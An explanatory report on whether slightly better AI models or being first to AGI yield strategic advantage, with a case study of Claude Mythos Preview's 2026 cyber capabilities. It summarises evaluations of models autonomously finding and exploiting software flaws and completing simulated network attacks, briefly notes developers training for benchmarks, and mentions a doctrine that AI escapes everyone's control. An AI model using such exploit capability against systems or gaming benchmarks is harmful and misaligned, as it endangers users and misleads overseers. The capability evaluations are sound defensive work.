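# Does a slightly better AI model change strategic advantage, and would being first to AGI?

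## What is being compared, and what counts as a strategic advantage?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people can. Many people in government and the AI industry believe that whoever builds it first will gain a large and perhaps permanent advantage. So far, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors have overtaken one another every few months. People disagree about whether AGI would break that pattern, partly because they mean different things by "AGI" and "advantage".

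### How one model succeeds another

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers make one by training a very large neural network on text and other data, which takes enormous amounts of compute (chips and the time spent running them), and then training it further to follow instructions and work through problems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) identifies a few breakthroughs. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed how much language models gain from size, training on human feedback turned such models into usable assistants, and "reasoning" models later did markedly better at coding, mathematics and science. Most releases are smaller improvements on earlier models and come every few months.

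An incremental model improves on its predecessor by about as much as the recent trend would predict, so it can be a large improvement when the trend is steep. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks a model can finish on its own, measured by how long a person would need to do them. Amadori and colleagues report that METR estimated in early 2025 that this length was doubling every seven months. On that trend, a model that handles tasks twice as long as the best model of seven months earlier is incremental, while one that achieved the same doubling after a single month would be well ahead of the trend.

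### Time lead and capability gap

A leader's advantage can be measured as a time lead or a capability gap. The time lead is how many months a follower needs to match the leader's current AI. The capability gap is how much more the leader's AI can do than the follower's at the same moment. The pace of progress links the two. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every *d* months, and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader's AI can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as the follower's can.

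With a time lead of seven months and METR's doubling time of seven months, the leader's AI can do tasks twice as long as the follower's, say eight hours against four. If progress sped up until the doubling time was one month, the same lead would let the leader's AI do tasks 2^7, or 128, times as long. The capability gap can even grow while the time lead shrinks. If the follower cut its delay from seven months to three while the doubling time fell from seven months to one, the gap would grow from twofold to eightfold.

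Task length is only one measure of capability, and an AI that handles tasks eight times as long doesn't necessarily make its owner eight times richer or safer. Still, the arithmetic shows why the length of a lead doesn't by itself determine its importance. It also shows why anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability caused by AI improving AI, will care about leads that would otherwise look trivial. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that a lead of months could be decisive in such a period.

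### What people mean by AGI

Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with introducing the term AGI around 2007, as a contrast to "narrow" AI such as a chess program. Current definitions differ largely in whether they say "most" or "all". OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024), defines it as AI that can "perform all tasks that humans can perform".

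AI that does most valuable work is considerably weaker than AI that does all of it, because the work left to people can hold up everything else. For example, a drug designed in an afternoon still has to wait for a trial if only people can run one. Restrepo (2025), another economist, distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In Restrepo's model, once AI does all the bottleneck work, output grows because compute grows. So anyone who assumes that the owner of AGI could outgrow its rivals by adding chips is relying on the stronger definition. A definition limited to cognitive work also leaves out manufacturing, so an AI that meets it might design a missile interceptor that somebody would still have to build.

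Official definitions can set the bar even higher. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress on China, describes AGI as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A company could meet OpenAI's definition and still be far from meeting the Commission's. The Commission's definition is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work.

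Some arguments depend almost entirely on how AGI is defined. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to AGI, sets the payoff for coming second at about zero because it assumes AGI would give the first mover superintelligent capabilities that dominate every field. Someone who uses the definition in OpenAI's Charter has no reason to accept that assumption without a further argument about how AGI in that sense leads to superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to treat AGI as a family of concepts with different strategic implications. One such concept is AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually everything. Another is AI that can carry out nearly all of AI research, which a system might do while still being poor at much else.

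Whether "first" has a clear meaning also depends on the definition of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites a test proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sets the threshold at 50% of jobs, weighted by pay. Several companies might cross that threshold within weeks of each other and argue about the order. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. Todd considers today's models impressively general but not yet AGI, and a reader who accepts the same facts about them could disagree by using a looser definition.

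On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across federal agencies (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Federal documents written after the order may therefore call an ordinary chatbot super intelligence. Outside government, the word typically still means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

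### Four grades of advantage

A first-mover advantage is any benefit that comes from having a capability before rivals do, whether or not it lasts. This definition is broad, so it helps to sort the benefits by how long they last and how much they let the holder do to others.

The lowest grade of advantage is commercial. The company with the best model wins customers and can charge more until a competitor releases something as good. The next grade is a temporary military or intelligence advantage. For example, a state can for some months find software flaws that its rivals have not yet found and repaired. Such an advantage may matter a great deal while it lasts, and a state that uses it in time may keep what it gained after the advantage ends.

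A lasting economic advantage is different because it persists even after the follower builds an equally good model. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for the extreme case, in which the leader's economic lead reinforces itself and the follower cannot restore the balance.

The highest grade is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean "a level of technological and other advantages" that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that advocates of racing rarely use Bostrom's phrase but mean the same thing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner of a "decisive economic and military advantage".

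A state could gain enough from AI to bargain harder, or even to be confident of winning a major war, and still not meet this definition of a decisive advantage, because victory would bring unacceptable losses or leave the rival able to resist. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was the stronger side but failed to install or keep the governments it wanted. Evidence that AGI would bring great power therefore does not by itself show that it would bring a decisive advantage.

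Expert views fall roughly into three groups, which Amadori and colleagues call doctrines. The "dominance doctrine" is the belief that the first to build superintelligence could easily neutralise all its opponents. The "extinction doctrine" is that AI will become that powerful but nobody, including whoever builds it first, will control it. The "replacement doctrine" is that AI will take over much human work without giving any one actor the means to prevail over the rest. Many experts give some weight to more than one of these views.

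### Who would be first

The first mover could be a company, a state or a coalition of states, and the length of a lead depends on which of these is being compared. If two American companies keep trading first place, for example, neither has a lasting lead, but the United States has led throughout.

A company's lead does not automatically belong to its government. The government may have to buy access, compel it by law or take it, and the company may also be selling the same model abroad. In 2024, for example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for multiyear authority to contract with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the highest defence priority rating for the supplies they need. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to run through "contract vehicles with AI companies".

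The size of the group that holds the advantage also matters. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace (2014) responded to the suggestion that the United States might have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. She thought that the country perhaps could have, but that any small group within the project would have found it hard. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with seizing everyone else's. OpenAI, however, warns in *Our principles* of a future in which a handful of companies hold power by controlling superintelligence.

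Amodei hopes the first mover will be a coalition. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. A coalition can pool more money and chips than any one member has, but its members must agree on who runs the systems and what to use them for.

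### How the race idea entered policy

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American worry about an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded the warning was a sales pitch. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022.

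In those years "the AI race" could still mean ordinary economic and military competition. Transformer reports that a more specific view spread through Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. Mateusz says this view became truly prominent in 2024, mostly because of two essays, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and one by Amodei.

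On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in a report that all twelve commissioners voted to approve. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the report cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI in order to gain a decisive advantage.

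Mateusz separates four claims that the proposal combined: that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good if the United States were the one to have it, that the country could gain it soon enough to justify the cost, and that racing would still be its best option after rivals had reacted. Someone could accept the first claim and still reject the last.

The Trump administration continued to describe AI development as a race but changed what winning meant. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the title "Winning the Race", opens with the president calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But as Asia Times quotes it, the plan argues for winning on the grounds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. A country can win that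 contest for market share and influence without being first to AGI. Some officials rejected the earlier goal of reaching AGI first outright. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Chinese policy has put less weight on AGI. Transformer notes that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. However, the five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" towards general AI. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but has not become the goal it is in Silicon Valley.

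People in Washington still talk about an AI race, though its goal has changed. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump played down the need for checks on AI development, saying he did not want to cede America's edge to China and that winning would itself help deal with the risks. The Commission's November 2026 report turned to more immediate matters. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), its AI proposals include security reviews for Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in sensitive American uses, and a rule that exporters of advanced chips to China certify that the sales do not crowd out American needs.

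## What does an actor gain from a model slightly better than its rivals' models?

An actor usually gains little from a slightly better model. The commercial advantage tends to be brief, and both companies and states need time to put any model to use. But in some settings a small difference in quality produces a large difference in results, and an actor that falls a little further behind with every release will eventually be far behind.

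### A five-point lead in November 2026

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Few models have taken every test, so Epoch infers how hard each test is by comparing models that took several of the same ones. A model scores higher by doing well on the harder tests. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

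Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. At that pace, a five-point gain takes a little over four months.

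The lead ended well before four months had passed. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* on 17 November, eight days after Fable's release, that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The four-month figure is the time the trend takes to climb five points from the best rival model on sale. OpenAI was already past that point, because a company that releases a model within days of its rival must have nearly finished it by then. The gap between released models can therefore overstate the gap between their developers, or understate it if the leader is holding back a better model.

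Short leads have been common. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models set a new record in Epoch AI's data, one every seven or eight weeks on average, and each beat the last by about two points. Google's two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, held the record for 16 and 23 days, whereas GPT-4 had held it for almost a year from March 2023. OpenAI made ten of the thirteen models, so the record often passed from one OpenAI model to another.

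Some of these leads may not have been real. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026 with 162.5 points against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, but Epoch's 90% ranges for the two scores overlap almost entirely. In November, Epoch changed its statistical method to estimate the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart and colleagues estimated a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it was more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

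Scores also change after publication, because Epoch re-estimates all of them together as new results arrive. Lee originally gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by November its score was 169. That three-point revision is more than half of Fable 5.2's lead. Epoch's new method is also sensitive to how perfect scores are treated, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

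### What one score leaves out

The model with the highest overall score may not be the best one for a particular task. When GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead with 166 points against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, Lee also calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. A company choosing a model to write code would have had reason to pick Fable.

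Other tests produce different rankings. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared models on 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering, and they called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive".

The index also omits time and money. Fable 5.2 came first on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 65 points. But O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, notes that it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and wrote almost four times as much text as the median model. That may suit an overnight legal review, but someone who needs an answer in seconds is better off with a faster model, even if it scores lower.

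Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to how well a model does a job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. When Hong repeated the test in November with the two new leading models, neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Developers sometimes train for benchmarks, which favour tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI cautions that AI progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

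More fundamentally, nobody has a natural unit of capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval. The step from 169 to 174 may be as "impressive" as the step from 149 to 154 without being as useful, and buyers and defence ministries care about usefulness.

### Why the benefits spread

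Buyers can switch between models, and they can also combine them. O'Shei describes the job of engineers who build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) as sending each task to a cheap, fast model first and calling the expensive one only when the cheap one gets stuck. A customer who works this way pays the leader only for the hardest tasks and is not locked in. Those tasks may be a minority. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than its cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends Fable for tasks that are difficult, complex or long (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

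A leading developer sometimes surpasses its own model before its rivals do. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Opus 5 about six weeks later, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks.

A given level of quality also gets cheaper quickly once it exists. Epoch AI found that between April 2023 and March 2025 the price of equivalent performance fell at least tenfold, and that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within about a year. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's later work suggests prices for a given level of performance are falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. The premium a developer earns for being ahead is therefore short-lived, and everyone else can reasonably wait when their work is not urgent.

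The newsletter AI Snake Oil makes the most general version of this argument. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, most of them in private companies, so secrets leak and rivals keep pace. The benefits come later, after organisations have designed products, trained staff and rearranged their work, which took decades with electricity and computing. If the process takes twenty years, a four-month lead at the start makes almost no difference to who ends up richer. The advantage goes to the country that puts the technology to use fastest, even if another country invented it.

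Military users have the same difficulty. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it (*AI and International Security*, 2026). He compared an unprepared service to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

This argument is strong for whole economies and armies but weaker for small, expert users. A trading firm, a team of hackers or an AI laboratory can start using a new model the day it gets access, without waiting for society to adapt. So the case that a small lead matters rests mostly on uses that need few people and little reorganisation.

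### Reliability over many steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the AI gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is *p*^*n*. With 50 steps, a model that is 90% accurate at each step completes the task 0.5% of the time, while one that is 99% accurate at each step completes it about 60% of the time.

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Longest task finished at least half the time |
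|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 steps |
| 98% | 36.4% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 60.5% | 68 steps |
| 99.5% | 77.8% | 138 steps |

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can handle. The models in the last two rows score almost the same on a short test, but one can do tasks twice as long as the other. According to Epoch AI, five points on its index appeared to correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's measure of task length when the index launched. If that still held in November 2026, Fable 5.2 could for a short time handle tasks about twice as long as GPT-6 Astra could.

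Most real releases improve less than the example, in which going from 90% to 99% removes nine errors in ten. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, up from 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If those scores are the share of tasks completed, and the steps are independent, errors per step fell by about a quarter, and the new model could handle tasks about 30% longer at the same rate of success. It also took roughly 40 minutes per task instead of 75. That is a good upgrade, but it wouldn't make the model reliable at tasks its predecessor almost always failed.

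The assumption that errors are independent is also questionable. An agent that checks its work can fix its mistakes. A 90% model that catches and repairs nine of every ten errors is as reliable as a 99% model without checks, so a follower with a weaker model and better checking may lose nothing. Retrying also helps if somebody can recognise a success. The weaker model in the original example would need about 190 attempts on average to finish the task once, and the stronger one fewer than two. A user who can check results cheaply should still choose the weaker model if each attempt with it costs less than about a hundredth as much. But errors that come from misunderstanding the task tend to recur at every attempt, and then neither checking nor retrying helps.

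### Thresholds in use

A model's usefulness can jump even when its capability improves smoothly. For each benchmark in its index, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's general score into its expected score on that test. Where the curve is steep, a little extra capability raises the expected score a lot. An example from outside work is the strategy game *Slay the Spire*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of their games at the basic difficulty. On the long-run trend, general scores rise only about seven points in six months.

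One kind of threshold is the point where AI becomes cheaper than a person. Suppose a person charges $100 for a job, and having an AI try it and someone check the result costs $40. If the AI fails, the person does the job after all. Trying the AI first costs $40 plus $100 times the chance of failure, so it saves money only if the AI succeeds more than 40% of the time. Raising a model's success rate from 38% to 42% therefore makes it worth buying for this job, but the buyer saves only $2 per job on average compared with hiring the person. Crossing a cost threshold can change who does the work well before it makes anyone much richer, and by the time the savings are large, rivals have probably crossed it too.

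A task that nobody could do before is different because no existing price limits the gain. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its new models, mentions software migrations that the company's engineers would otherwise have found infeasible, and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was produced in 30 hours. For an organisation stuck on such a problem, the advantage of the best model over the second-best may be the entire value of the solution. The same can be true of a weapon design or a way into an enemy's network.

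### Contests

A rival's slightly better model makes one's own results worse in a contest, though in most work it leaves them unchanged. Rating systems such as the one used in chess convert a difference in strength into a chance of winning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives an example in which two equal rating gains raise a player's chance of beating a rival from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. Repetition magnifies the advantage, so a side that wins 55% of independent contests has about an 84% chance of winning most of a series of 101, and one that wins 60% has about a 98% chance. Trading firms competing over the same price movements are in roughly this position.

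Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, describe a sharper effect in planning. Some moves are traps that look attractive to a planner who doesn't look far enough ahead. If the harm appears eight decisions later, a planner who sees nine decisions ahead can set the trap for an opponent who sees only seven. Improving from three decisions ahead to five would not help either side with this trap. So as one side's planning improves, it gains little for a while and then suddenly has options its opponent cannot detect. They give rearranging military supply lines as the classic case.

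This argument remains theoretical. Nobody has shown how many index points it takes to look one decision further ahead in a real campaign, where weather, bad intelligence and unreliable people limit how far ahead anyone can usefully plan. Hidden information can also hurt the stronger side as well as help it, because an opponent who knows it is outmatched can refuse tempting offers altogether.

In some conflicts, once a model is good enough, acting quickly matters more than having the best model. Bogaart and colleagues describe an Epoch experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, studied security fixes that had not yet reached users. Without human help, it built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, but it failed against Chrome. Mantell and Stewart report Epoch's best estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by six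 or seven months in cybersecurity. An attacker with GLM 5.3 has to act before users install the fix, and a rival's better model does not protect users who have yet to install it.

### Many small steps

The thirteen record-setting models between September 2024 and June 2026 gained only about two points each, so missing any single upgrade would not have been a disaster. Together, though, they gained 26 points. If five points still meant a doubling of task length, someone who kept using the first model would be limited to tasks less than a thirtieth as long as the last one could handle.

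A follower that copies every advance four months later stays four months behind, and on a steady trend the capability gap also stays the same. If the follower improves more slowly, the gap grows each year. By Epoch AI's figures, the best models with reasoning improved by 14 points a year, and the best without it by 6. Rivals copied the method within months, but a developer that had missed it would have fallen behind by 8 points a year, or 16 points after two years, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier.

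Pruet and colleagues add that gains in mathematics, coding, writing and other skills have tended to arrive together, so whoever reaches one important threshold first will probably reach many of them first. The split between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 shows that this doesn't always hold when the leaders are close. It is more plausible when one actor is well behind on everything, such as a country without access to frontier models. Governments worry most about the gap between the United States and China. A follower may find it harder to keep pace if the best AI also speeds up research on the next model.

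### When a single release could matter

One incremental release changes an actor's position only if three conditions hold at once. The model must make something possible or affordable that rivals' models do not, the actor must have exclusive access to it, and some use of it must produce results before rivals catch up. If a rival will match the model in *L* months and a use takes *T* months to produce results, *T* must be less than *L*, and the benefit ends after *L* − *T* months unless the results themselves last.

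Claude Fable 5.2 may have met the first condition for a few hard technical problems. It failed the second in most fields because Anthropic sold it to the public from the first day, for $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) read and $40 per million written, so competitors could buy it too. The exceptions were cybersecurity and biology, where Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2, the same model without Fable's strong safeguards in those areas, only to organisations it had approved. A general-purpose rival appeared within eight days, which is enough time to break into a computer system or settle a mathematical problem but far too little to retrain an army.

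A developer could meet the second condition by not selling the model. Pat Fitch, deputy director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that the actor that "goes quiet" to build fusion power or a $500 electric car could own the world's economy. But power stations and car factories take years to build, so this plan needs either a lead of years or an AI that can speed up construction as well as design. With a lead of weeks or months, the promising uses are those that finish quickly and have lasting benefits, such as copying an adversary's secrets or finding and fixing flaws in one's own software. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, came closer than most releases to meeting all three conditions.

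## Did Claude Mythos Preview change who had the advantage in 2026?

Claude Mythos Preview gave the organisations that could use it an advantage in computer security for a few months. There is no public sign that it shifted the balance of power between the United States and China. An OpenAI model matched it on some tests within weeks, and people could not repair flaws nearly as fast as Mythos Preview found them. How much American intelligence agencies gained from it is secret.

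### From restricted release to government ban

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not offer it to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, so it gave early access to organisations whose software much of the world relies on. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations could use the model to repair their own systems. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use. In June it added about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

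On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic launched a successor in two versions: Claude Fable 5 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a few Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general sale the next day.

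### How far ahead the model was

To break into a system, an attacker has to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on each ability separately. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend, with a range of one to five months.

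A model on the old trend would have reached this level in about November. But GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, so the gap between the two models equaled roughly four months of ordinary progress. The ranges are wide, so the gap could be much smaller or larger.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software that its maintainers had reportedly already examined with several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws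 were serious. That still matters, because somebody has to check each report.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had Claude Mythos Preview attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. The simulated networks had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

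### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI seems to have lasted a few weeks at most. AISI dates the jumps made by both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 to April 2026. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The technology site The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 also completed the network attack, in two of ten attempts. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out on 13 May, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, that anyone could already buy GPT-5.5.

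But AISI had used an early version of Mythos Preview in that comparison. Epoch AI found that the version Glasswing's partners received was much better at exploitation than GPT-5.5, and that several of the tests in use were too easy to show the difference. When AISI tested the later version, it completed the network attack twice as often as GPT-5.5, which by then had succeeded in three in ten attempts.

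OpenAI closed this larger gap by the summer. It gave GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June, about eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In July, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on AISI's network attack test, ahead even of Mythos 5. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI therefore lasted between zero and about three months, depending on the test.

It is harder to say when Google caught up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), counts four publicly released closed models that had completed the network attack but does not name them. Google could protect its own software without catching up, because it had been a Glasswing partner from the first day.

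Chinese developers took longer. The leading ones publish open-weight models, which outsiders can test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best of them, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, four to seven months behind the closed frontier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2, released in June, similar in cybersecurity to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Results on the network attack show where Chinese models stood that summer:

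| Model | Date | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, roughly matched the best American model from February but not the best from April. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate exploitation test with 41 tasks, it never gained control of the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading models did so in 20 tasks on average.

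On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, above both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI had called that benchmark essentially saturated in June, so a high score on it is weak evidence of parity. On the harder exploitation test, CometAPI's *Tekniske spesifikasjoner for GLM-5.3*, a vendor's page, lists GLM-5.3 at 54.4% and Mythos 5 at 78.0%. The American lead over China in exploitation therefore probably lasted more than four months. AISI cautioned that the usual lag does not predict when open-weight models will match a sudden jump like this one.

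A closed Chinese system might have been further along. The security company 360 presented what its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called the "Chinese Mythos". According to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*, the company claimed to have found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese government had confirmed 105. Zhou admitted that the system was 20–30% less capable than American models.

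The price premium also shrank. Once the free use ran out, Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written for Mythos Preview. By November it was selling the more capable Fable 5.2 for about a third as much.

### What the partners did with it

The best evidence that the head start was useful comes from Firefox. Its developer, Mozilla, fixed 271 security flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that Mozilla fixed almost 20 times as many Firefox security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kind of flaw.

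Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) says about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

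Many of those reports were only weeks old, so a low count in May proves little. The later figures were not much better. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, audited Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months into the project and counted 202 repairs out of 26,153 findings. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. The repair counts leave out most of what the partners fixed in their own products, so they understate the project's benefits, but they show that little of the open-source backlog had been cleared.

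A weaker model sometimes did more good because its users could act faster. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies repairing their own code.

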